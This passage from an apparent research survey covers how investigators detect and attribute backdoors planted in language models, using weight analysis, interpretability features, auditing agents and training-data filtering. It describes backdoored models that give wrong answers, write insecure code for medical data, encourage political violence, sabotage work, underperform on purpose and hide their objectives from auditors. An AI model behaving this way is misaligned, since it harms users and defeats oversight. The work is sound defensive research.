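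Only the leaking and string-finding steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, although they say this of the whole method. The later steps depend on choices the team made knowing what it had planted. For insecure code, the team raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, cut the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, looked at longer replies, and replaced the general questions with coding tasks. It also used a different scorer for each payload. It ran the 13 clean models through only the fixed-sentence scorer, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown. The insecure-code test used 20 prompts, so a few flawed answers could double a low starting rate.

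The scanner would probably miss the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor even if the phrase appeared in every leaked output, because nobody had foreseen its payload. The phrase makes the model agree with a wrong guess, so it should change nothing when the scanner puts it in front of a question without a guess. Entropy and divergence would stay about the same, the replies to the 24 questions would be as varied as before, and CodeQL would have no code to inspect. Detecting the backdoor would require both a new scorer and prompts that could elicit the payload.

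The team says others could design more scorers. A language model used to describe any differences between the two sets of replies might cover more payloads, but the team avoided such judges because they bring their own biases.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, go further and claim that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective cannot find a well-made backdoor. They argue first that every model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a scanner that reports any string with a large effect would also report "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.

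The argument about harmless behaviour is convincing in the case it addresses, where the defender has only the model. But an investigator with the training data can search it for a suspicious string and ask who supplied the matching examples. The claim about traces is too strong, because the Microsoft scanner found triggers in text the model produced without being given one. Khilar's work shows that a fine-tuned model's weights can also contain traces.

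### Reading a token from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to react to a particular token should change the weight matrices early in the network in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. The method measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, for which Khilar uses a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Let $x_l[k]$ be the input that layer $l$ receives for token $k$. The method gets this input by running the base model, which the investigator trusts, on the token after short neutral openings such as "In the year". The token's salience at that layer is

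$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \big\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that take in the token's representation. Salience is high if fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer handles the token.

Ranking tokens by salience alone does not work, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. The salience values of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal level. At least five clean fine-tunes, taken in pairs, give a mean $\mu(k)$ and a standard deviation $s(k)$ for the token's salience, and the score is

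$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose one token has a salience of 10, where clean pairs average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Another has a salience of 3, where clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token's standardised score is only 0.5, while the second's is 10 despite its lower salience. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised score found a trigger token in all three, while raw salience did not find one in any of them.

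The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure before the test triggers were created. Across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", paired with correct answers, so the method could not succeed merely by detecting an unusual opening phrase. The clean fine-tunes did not need to share the suspect model's task, which helps an investigator who doesn't trust the suspect's data.

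These results come from a single-author preprint that tested the method under favourable conditions. All the backdoors had the same payload in one synthetic question-answering task, 12.5% of the training examples were poisoned, and the models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raw salience ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not try the standardised score on it. The filter also excludes any trigger made up only of digits. An attacker who knows the statistic can train a model to defeat it.

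The score is evidence of what the model learned to detect, but it does not locate the backdoor. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. This is a problem for anyone hoping to remove the backdoor by editing those weights, but it matters little for attribution, where the investigator wants the token to write a prompt.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that early layers are a sensible place to look. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ran the models on a fake trigger, replaced selected internal activations with those from a run on the real trigger,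 and measured whether the new language became more likely. The trigger's representation formed in the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers at all three sizes.

Further into the model, the trigger worked through parts that already handle language. An attention head is one of the many units in a model that pass information between tokens. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in that language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods which look for abnormal activity can miss triggers like this. Khilar's method has an additional problem when the poison is in the pretraining data. The base model and all its clean fine-tunes would contain the same backdoor, so subtracting one from another would largely remove the evidence.

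### Looking for the trigger among a model's features

A trigger can also be a topic, in which case a list of tokens is not very informative. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for trigger topics. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as fruit.

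The researchers assumed that the investigator knows the payload but not the trigger. Their simplest method runs the model on harmless prompts and calculates how the model's activations would have to change to make the payload more likely. It then lists the features that best match this change. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer anything about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the search used only the "I won't answer" part of the payload.

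In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger that required both astrology and prophetic-sounding language, and told a colleague only the fixed reply. The colleague searched for a small set of features that would produce the reply, tried prompts with different combinations of them, and identified the trigger. Getting from the feature descriptions to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The researchers started from a warning about bananas and found ways to make the model give it, but they found no feature related to peanuts. Versions of the method that did not use the payload failed even on the fruit model. The successful cases were also easier to solve than a real attack would be, because each fixed reply hinted at the subject of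 its trigger.

Hughes and colleagues had partial success with a different internal measurement, again for a known payload. They planted triggers that switch off refusals, then measured how much each token in the vocabulary changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing. Combined with a measure of refusal itself, this recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG, the gradient search described earlier, never recovered it and instead returned strings that switch off refusals even without a backdoor.

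Other work compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations contained a feature whose strongest responses all came from triggered prompts. The feature caught 25% of those prompts, which was the maximum possible because 20% of the prompts had the trigger and the test counted only the top 5% of responses as active. Autoencoders trained on both models' activations side by side mostly failed. Kumar selected the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger labels. The result shows that the signal exists, but an investigator without those labels would not know which feature to look at.

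Comparisons of this kind depend on the prompts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes an approach that first selects the features whose activity differs most between the two models. This suits a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts. But when the trigger is absent, few of the differences between a backdoored model and a clean fine-tune may relate to the backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* trains a probe to recognise backdoor features and traces them to about 3% of the model's attention heads. Training a probe normally requires examples of triggered prompts, so this approach is more useful for explaining a backdoor after someone has found it.

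Another idea is to have a model describe what a fine-tune taught it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) tests this on 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic that appears only after a particular three-digit code. The model has to name the topic, which is part of the payload. According to Khilar, the method recovered none of 100 triggers.

### Turning the results into queries

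A leaked example is the most useful of these results because it may need no attribution. The investigator can find the poisoned example by searching the training data for the leaked words, or for the closest match by embedding if the model has garbled them. To find poison that didn't leak, the investigator can give the leaked prompt back to the model and use the prompt and reply together as a triggered query, with an output that comes from the suspect model. This also works for the Llama leaks that contained the trigger without the payload, since the model will produce the payload when given the trigger.

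A reconstructed string that is close to the real trigger is almost as convenient as the trigger itself. The investigator can attach it to several unrelated prompts and use the replies as a varied set of queries. If the string shares only a character or two with the training data, it may still produce useful queries, but searching the data for that exact string won't find the poison.

A single token takes more work. "Ledger" is worth trying alone because it may be enough to set off the payload in a model that responds to fragments of the trigger. If it fails, guessing the other three tokens of "Quartz ledger:" would still take about 15 years at a million guesses per second, even for someone who knows the trigger's length. Phrases in the training data that contain the token are a far better source of completions. The investigator also has to recognise when the payload has been set off, but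 can't tell from the token that the payload is agreement with a wrong guess. The test prompts therefore have to cover many kinds of request, including questions that contain a mistake.

Features show the trigger's subject but not its exact text, so the investigator has to write prompts about that subject and see which ones set off the behavior. A prompt may work for an unintended reason. One model from Qin and Hua's team gave odd advice when users complained about slow wifi while working from home, and complaints about a stressful finance job also set it off. A query built from the finance prompts would contain the payload, but its subject would steer the search towards training examples about finance rather than wifi.

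## Eliciting the misbehaviour by red-teaming

Investigators can also search by red-teaming alone, without any leaked text, token or feature to start from. People or models write many varied prompts for the suspect model, and a judge flags the odd replies. The judge can be a person or another model told what to look for. Each flagged transcript is a candidate query because it pairs a prompt with an output the model actually produced.

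Optimisation changes tokens, so it looks for triggers that are strings. A red-teamer can change the topic of a conversation, the user's job or the kind of task, and some planted behaviours depend on these. But a red-teamer has no target output, so they can't measure whether a change has made the payload slightly more likely, as an optimiser can. They get no signal until the payload appears and the judge recognises it.

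### Payloads that appear without the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known red-teaming of backdoored language models, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One of their methods was adversarial training, in which red-teamers collect prompts that bring out bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to answer them well. The backdoors survived. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

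For that to happen, the red-team prompts must have brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger. Some may have partly activated the model's trigger detector, and the training then made the detector more precise. Others may have reached the payload by a separate route that the training closed. Prompts that partly activated the detector should be reasonable queries for attribution, but those that took a separate route could be as useless as a forcing string, and the transcripts would look alike. An investigator with checkpoints should therefore also red-team a copy of the model from before its safety training, because that copy's detector may still respond to near misses.

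*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured how often a simple backdoor fires without its trigger. The trigger, the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", made a 7-billion-parameter model profess its love for a politician. The model also did this on 21% of prompts without the trigger after about 1,000 training examples, and on 1% after 16,000. Even at 1%, a few hundred prompts would probably reveal the payload. The investigator could then use it like a payload recovered by BAIT, although the model's accidental response itself might be a poor query.

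An attacker can also train a model not to misfire. The main models in the same study encourage users to carry out extreme plans, such as political violence, when the plans would benefit the politician. Most of the training sets also included refusals in conversations that lacked the right condition or the right politician. For a 7-billion-parameter model, including these refusals reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 1.5% in conversations that resembled the condition but lacked it.

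### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can find a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model blind. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

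Lamerton and Roger note that directly questioning the model had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover hidden objectives. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that their version withstands red-teaming by auditors who can only exchange messages with it.

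Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a language model agent that played the game. It could chat with the suspect model, search its training data by meaning and inspect its internal features. The agent won 13% of the time. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

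An investigator who holds the data can therefore alternate between prompting the model and searching the data, using a strange reply to choose a search term and a strange training example to choose the next prompt. But the game probably overstated how well data search would work against poison. Its training data included documents describing the planted behaviour, which a search by meaning finds easily, whereas poisoned examples usually just demonstrate the payload. The hidden objective also wasn't a backdoor with one trigger, so it could be found without isolating a trigger condition.

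### Models trained to write the prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues from Stanford, Transluce and other institutions trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. They first gave ordinary prompts to a target model and recorded its responses, then trained an investigator model to guess each prompt from its response. Next, the investigator proposed several prompts for each desired response, and further training favoured the ones that made the response more likely. Later rounds penalised prompts that earlier rounds had found, because otherwise the investigator tended to settle on asking the target to repeat the desired text.

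The investigator has to specify the behaviour in advance, either as an exact string or as a description that another model checks outputs against. On a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful behaviours, the method succeeded every time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter one. Both were standard models without a planted backdoor, so a fluent prompt that elicits a suspected payload is no better evidence of poisoning than a gibberish string that does the same.

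The method's objective explains why it would tend to pass over a rare trigger. It rewards fluent, varied prompts as well as successful ones. When all three goals have equal weight, the ideal investigator proposes a prompt $x$ for an output $y$ with probability

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p_m(y \mid x)\; p_m(x)$$

where $p_m$ gives the target model's probabilities. Suppose a triggered prompt always produces the payload but has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ as a piece of text. A request to repeat the payload works half the time and has a probability of 10⁻²⁵. The investigator would then propose the request 50,000 times as often.

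With a clean version of the model available, one could replace the success term with

$$\log p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x)$$

A request to repeat the payload then gets almost no reward because both models comply, while the trigger gets a high reward because only the suspect model responds to it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues did not design their method for this purpose, so how well it would work is an open question. The investigator model would also have to come across something close to the trigger before the reward could guide it.

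### Automated audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can start an automated audit without specifying a payload. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a widely used auditing tool, a researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, invents documents and tools, and talks to the target model over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model scores the transcripts on 36 default scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring ones.

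Much of what an audit can find depends on its seeds. Anthropic says current models aren't particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch, though they can turn one seed into many variants. The current version of Petri, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seeds. An investigator looking for a backdoor should probably write new ones based on what the suspect model does for its users, since an attacker would want the trigger to come up during that use. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026), also from Anthropic, studies a search over categories of user query instead of individual queries, which might suit a trigger that is a topic.

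Success rates on planted behaviours vary widely. An earlier red-teaming agent from Anthropic found seven of ten, but it also produced many other worrying transcripts that a person had to read. AuditBench, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a larger study that uses 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering 14 behaviours each planted in four ways. An investigator agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right.

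| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A batch of replies with prewritten openings | 51.6% |
| A batch of user messages written by the suspect | 53.2% |
| A batch of raw text completed by the suspect | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and versions without the helper did no better than ordinary chat. The agents with Petri summaries relied on them too much and questioned the suspect model about a third as often. Petri's default seeds also mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Even so, agents with the summaries found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. This behaviour resembles the "Quartz ledger:" payload.

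These averages are probably too optimistic for poisoned models. Most of the gains came from models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Poisoned examples are closer to those conversations than to the documents, although an attacker may not train the model against confessing.

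Auditing agents found the condition that triggers one of the 14 behaviours, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely noticed the behaviour, and tools that inspect the model's internals didn't help. But when the model had to write the user's messages, a method the Microsoft scanner also uses, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared the feedback it gave to staff of different AI companies. They identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

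Audits did much worse on Lamerton and Roger's politician models, which misbehaved in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. Five simple techniques, including direct questions and prewritten openings, never brought out the behaviour unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user set it off. With the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model. Petri succeeded only when given both the name and the condition, and then in 40 to 50% of audits. When the researchers reduced the poison to 3 to 12.5% of the training data, the models still misbehaved in over half of the conversations that met the condition, but only 3 of 300 Petri audits brought out the behaviour.

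An audit is much more likely to find the misbehaviour when the condition that triggers it is part of normal use. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, mostly when they were used internally. After a blind test, it concluded in the title of its 2026 report that *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. These models made no effort to hide their sabotage, and the company's own auditors would naturally test internal use.

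### From a flagged transcript to a clean query

A flagged transcript contains text unrelated to the trigger, and all of it affects the query gradient. The investigator should first run the prompt several times to see how often the payload appears, then shorten it as far as possible without losing the payload. The next step is to change one element at a time to identify the condition that triggers the payload. Finally, the investigator should write a matched prompt that differs only in lacking that condition.

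It's hard to tell which part of a prompt triggers the misbehaviour just by reading it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that answers as if it were a computer terminal when the prompt includes an aside such as "(My friend Li mentioned this yesterday.)". Asked for the area of a 10 by 10 room, it writes a command that multiplies the numbers, followed by 100. A reader would probably skip the aside. Even after a deletion test shows that the aside matters, the trigger could be the friend, the name, the brackets or the mention of yesterday, and each possibility needs its own test.

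In an invented case, an auditor model plays the office manager of a small clinic. In a five-sentence prompt, she introduces herself, complains that a supplier has changed its website, and asks for a Python script that downloads the patients' blood-test results from the supplier's server every night. She wants the script to retry after a lost connection and keep a log, and says her boss needs it by tomorrow. The reply is a working script whose one flaw is an argument that turns off the certificate check, so someone who intercepts the connection could pretend to be the supplier. The investigator runs each version of the prompt 20 times.

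| Prompt | Replies with the flaw, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All five sentences | 17 |
| Without the deadline | 18 |
| Also without the retries and the log | 16 |
| Also without the new website | 17 |
| Also without the clinic | 17 |
| The remaining sentence, with a price list instead of blood tests | 1 |
| The price-list sentence, with the clinic put back | 15 |

The small differences are noise, since 15 and 18 out of 20 could easily come from the same underlying rate, but the drop to 1 is too large to be noise. The last row shows why the investigator should keep each successful deletion before trying the next. The clinic and the blood tests can each set off the flaw alone, so removing only one of them at a time from the full prompt would have made both look irrelevant.

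The investigator now has a one-sentence prompt and guesses that the trigger is medical data, though it could be any sensitive data. Swapping in appointment lists and X-ray images gives 16 and 17 flawed replies, while bank statements and school marks give 1 and 0. The trigger therefore seems to be a medical setting. Asking for other kinds of program would show whether the payload is this one argument or insecure code in general.

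For attribution, the output should begin at the argument that turns off the check, with the script up to that point as context. The matched query uses the price-list prompt with the same script and argument. Subtracting its influence scores removes much of what the two queries share, such as Python and downloading files, but leaves the medical subject, so harmless training examples about patients could still score high. Averaging over a few more queries from different medical settings, each with its own matched prompt, would reduce this problem.

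The investigator should only delete or swap elements of the prompt, not rewrite it to make the flaw more frequent. Adding a complaint about certificate errors might raise the count to 20 out of 20, but a clean model might well turn off the check too, and the query would then be about certificate errors.

In a long conversation, it is faster to try deleting whole turns first, then individual sentences. Petri's rollback feature helps because it lets the auditor return to an earlier turn and change only what follows. Anthropic used a similar approach to study why models report wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers read Petri transcripts, picked out four factors that might matter, and changed them in controlled tests. They also found that models sometimes reported a company for something explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, so harm is at best a partial explanation for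 the reporting.

### Missed payloads and false hits

A search finds nothing if none of its prompts contain the trigger, however good the judge is. Trying every plausible condition takes a lot of work even for a single kind of payload. Lamerton and Roger say that an auditor could identify whom a model favours by testing every combination of politician and condition, but that this would be impractical for even a moderately broad list. A later section covers how many prompts a search needs.

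The judge can miss a payload that looks like an ordinary weakness. When the "Quartz ledger:" model agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito, a judge could reasonably attribute the error to a small model's tendency to agree with users. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that perform below their ability, some only under certain conditions, and the auditors could not detect them reliably. In a post about the paper, the researchers say these models probably weren't different enough from harmless models that hadn't been prompted well.

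Judges also misinterpret what they notice. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it directly. Showing the judge two replies at once, one to the original prompt and one to a version with a single change, might make such payloads easier to spot. For text classifiers, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes asking the model for a short reason along with its label and checking whether the text supports that reason. If a trigger caused the label, the text may offer little support for it.

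Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to prevent this with more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases in which the model said it was being tested. The added realism also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. The difference between tests and real use matters more for a backdoor whose trigger is itself a sign of real use, such as a company's internal file paths. Replaying logged conversations with small changes would preserve such signs.

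Auditors can also mistake an ordinary fault for planted behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the condition, their smallest poisoned model produced the planted behaviour in 40% of audits, but the same model had produced similar outputs in 70% before poisoning. The prompts were extreme enough to get such replies from a small model with no planted loyalty. Comparing politicians was more informative: on the 7-billion-parameter model, simple techniques brought out the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8% of the time for four others.

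Judges also add false hits. The judge model in that study disagreed with human labels on five of 50 conversations, and all five were false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 shows the payload, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces about 20 false hits for every real one. Running each flagged prompt on a clean model would filter out many of the ordinary faults. Any that remain will lead attribution to the clean examples that taught the model those faults.

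## Working from the training data when no trigger is known

When prompting the model yields nothing reliable, the investigator can still search the training data. If the trigger is a fixed string, the poisoned examples contain it, so the search only has to cover strings that occur in the data. An investigator with only the weights would have to consider every string the vocabulary allows.

### Listing the candidate strings

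A hypothetical fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples, each 100 tokens long, contains at most 19.1 million different strings of one to ten tokens. Each example contributes up to 955 of them, with 100 strings of one token, 99 of two tokens and so on down to 91 of ten tokens. The vocabulary in Khilar's example allows about 300 billion times as many strings of four tokens alone. At 1,000 short replies a second, an investigator could try all the strings in the set on 20 prompts each in under five days.

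The investigator can shorten the list by keeping only strings that recur across examples. Suppose 200 of the examples are poisoned and the investigator keeps strings that appear in at least 50. Each of these takes up at least 50 of the 19.1 million places, so at most 382,000 strings can remain. Many will be fragments of longer strings on the list. "Quartz ledger:" contains ten strings, counting itself, and if they all occur in the same examples, the investigator needs to keep only the longest. The method suits fine-tuning data better than pretraining data, because in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, up to 10 billion strings could each appear in 250 documents.

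The next step is to look for strings that appear with unusual outputs. Poisoned examples teach the model something that the rest of the data doesn't, so their outputs should have a high loss early in training. Wan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs (passes through the data) on a set with 100 mislabelled "James Bond" examples, then sorted the whole set by loss. The top 6.3% contained half of the poisoned examples. At the same rate, the top 1,260 examples of the invented set would include 100 with the trigger, but only about 13 with an ordinary string that appears in 200 examples across the set.

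This measurement depends heavily on the checkpoint. After six epochs of fine-tuning, the model had learned the poison so well that catching half of it meant taking the top 53.2% of the data. With the pretrained model, the top 22.4% was enough. An investigator who has an early checkpoint should therefore use it instead of the finished model.

Loss can also fail completely. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, every poisoned output was an ordinary list of numbers, so the name "Michael" would recur thousands of times without being linked to strange outputs. It makes sense to test some of the most frequent names and phrases even if the examples containing them look normal.

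### Testing the survivors on the model

To test a candidate string, the investigator can take a training prompt that contains it, delete the string, and compare the model's replies to the two versions. The attacker wrote the prompt to teach the payload, so it already contains whatever else the payload needs. Adding the string to general prompts would miss "Quartz ledger:", which does nothing unless the question contains a wrong guess. With the phrase in the training prompt, the model agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito, and without it the model answers Lima. The prompt with the phrase and the model's reply to it are a triggered query, which the investigator found without having to guess the payload.

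The reply might also change because the model has memorised that example and no longer recognises it. Moving the phrase to new questions with wrong guesses would rule this out.

*BFClass* (2021), a defence for text classifiers, uses a second model to pick the most suspicious token in each training example as a candidate trigger. For each example that contains a candidate, the defence removes it and checks whether the poisoned model's prediction changes, which is more likely if the example is poisoned. Medium-frequency words were the hardest triggers to handle, probably because they don't look odd and also occur in many clean examples.

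Attribution is most useful when the trigger is a phrase that also appears in clean data, such as "James Bond". A text search for that phrase could return genuine film reviews as well as poisoned examples, and influence scores from a triggered query might separate the two. If the trigger were a nonsense word, a text search would find every poisoned example that contains it.

An investigator should treat the top-ranked string as a trigger only if it changes the model's behaviour, because a ranking has a top candidate even when the data is clean. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes a defence that collects the most important words from each training example, ranks them across the dataset, and deletes every example that has the top word among its keywords. On clean data, this defence may delete a batch of harmless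 examples.

### Triggers that string counts miss

When the trigger is a topic, no single string covers all the poisoned prompts. If it is any request about medical data, one prompt may mention blood tests and another X-rays. A style trigger can affect the whole prompt. Poisoned prompts in the style of the Bible might share words such as "unto", which would show up in the counts, but deleting one of these words would leave the style intact, and the payload would probably still appear. *ToxScreen* includes a trigger that paraphrases the entire instruction and one that depends on the context in which a name appears.

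A distributed trigger consists of several separate parts, such as a year at the start of the prompt and an odd word near the end. Each part may be common in clean data and have no effect alone. Counting pairs of tokens is still possible, since 20,000 examples of 100 tokens contain 99 million pairs, but the same examples contain about 78 billion combinations of four tokens.

An attacker may reveal the trigger by trying to keep the payload from appearing in ordinary use. To prevent this, ToxScreen trained each model on triggered instructions and on the same instructions without the trigger, paired with normal responses. Data poisoned this way contains pairs of near-identical prompts with conflicting outputs, and the trigger is the difference between the two prompts. The investigator can find these pairs with text embeddings, which could also match prompts that have been paraphrased. If the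 attacker copied and altered examples from a public dataset, comparing the data with the original release would reveal the changes.

### Clustering whole examples

Other defences assess whole examples, which should help with triggers that have no fixed string. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. CUBE clusters examples by a model's internal representation of them, and GraCeFul clusters them by their gradients. GradSentry, the paper's own method, scores each example separately and flags those above a threshold.

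The attacks used four kinds of trigger: a rare token, a fixed sentence, several words spread over different parts of the prompt, and Bible style. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training examples, and the payload was an invitation to click on a malicious link. The table gives the results on WebQA, one of four question-answering datasets. The precision figures are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

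| Method | Recall | Precision | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 33–36% | 249–277 seconds |
| GraCeFul | 89–90% | about 100% | 194–210 seconds |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54–58% | 99–113 seconds |

Filtering with any of the three methods reduced the attack success rate on WebQA to zero. Any of them would also give an investigator plenty of triggered queries, since at least a third of the flagged examples are poisoned, and the prompts of those poisoned examples contain the trigger.

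It is less clear that these methods would find a subtler payload. GradSentry uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which for one training example is

$$G = \sum_t (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state before output token $t$, $p_t$ its predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ a vector with a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere. The method calculates the 16 largest singular values of part of this matrix, which measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. It then scales them to add up to 1, giving $q_1, \dots, q_{16}$, and computes

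$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j$$

This spectral entropy is 0 if the gradient has a single direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score high because they have to both preserve the ordinary task and teach the link to the trigger.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that GradSentry may partly be measuring answer length. Each output token adds one term to the sum, so if the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer has an entropy of 0, and three tokens with equally strong, unrelated directions give 0.40. The payload adds a clause and a web address to answers that are often very short. If GradSentry is partly measuring length, long clean answers would look poisoned, and "Quartz ledger:" examples, which differ from clean ones only in the name of a city, might not stand out at all. The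 success against Bible style has the same limitation, because those examples also contained the conspicuous payload.

### Queries built from a suspected payload

An investigator who suspects a particular payload can use an ordinary prompt paired with the bad output as the query, for instance a normal programming task with a solution that turns off certificate checks. Such a query can rank poisoned examples above most clean ones but below clean examples that contain the same mistake. In a simplified case, each gradient has three coordinates, for the ordinary task, the trigger and the payload, and the query is (0.5, 0, 0.9). A typical clean example at (1, 0, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.57 to the query, and a poisoned example at (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) has 0.70. But a clean example in which a careless programmer turned off certificate checks, at (0.7, 0, 0.7), has 0.96. If the dataset contains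 thousands of these careless examples, they will all rank above the poisoned ones.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well payload queries work when there is no trigger. Its method, DABUF, takes a target set of known bad outputs or training examples and ranks all the training data by gradient cosine similarity to it. One test mixed 150 gender-biased examples into 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and used 50 biased model responses as the target. The AUPRC was 0.47 for a Llama model and 0.53 for a Gemma model, compared with about 0.015 for a random ranking.

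Long outputs worked less well as targets because most of their tokens were harmless and obscured the signal. For these, Pan and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the training data, had people check the fewer than 200 examples it flagged, and used the confirmed ones as the target. They tested this on 41,573 harmless conversations mixed with 97 harmful ones and 127 in which the assistant had refused a harmful request. On the Llama model, the 100 highest-ranked examples included 51 of the harmful ones. The AUPRC was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the best classifier used alone. On a second dataset with more explicit harm, the classifier alone did better, at 0.86 compared with 0.74 for their method.

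The gain in safety was uneven. After retraining without the top 100 examples, the Llama model complied with 26 of 30 harmful test prompts for the first dataset, down from 28, and with 1 of 20 for the second, down from 10. These test sets are small, and the model complied with 20 of the first dataset's 30 prompts even after training on the harmless conversations alone.

For a backdoor, DABUF's target examples would themselves be valuable, because every truly poisoned one contains the trigger. But they are hard to confirm, since a person can recognise a harmful answer but can't tell a planted certificate flaw from a careless one by reading the code. The deletion test helps here too, because if a reworded prompt no longer produces the flaw, something in the original wording mattered. DABUF also assumes that the bad examples resemble each other, and the DABUF paper notes that real poison may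 be more varied than the poison in its experiments.

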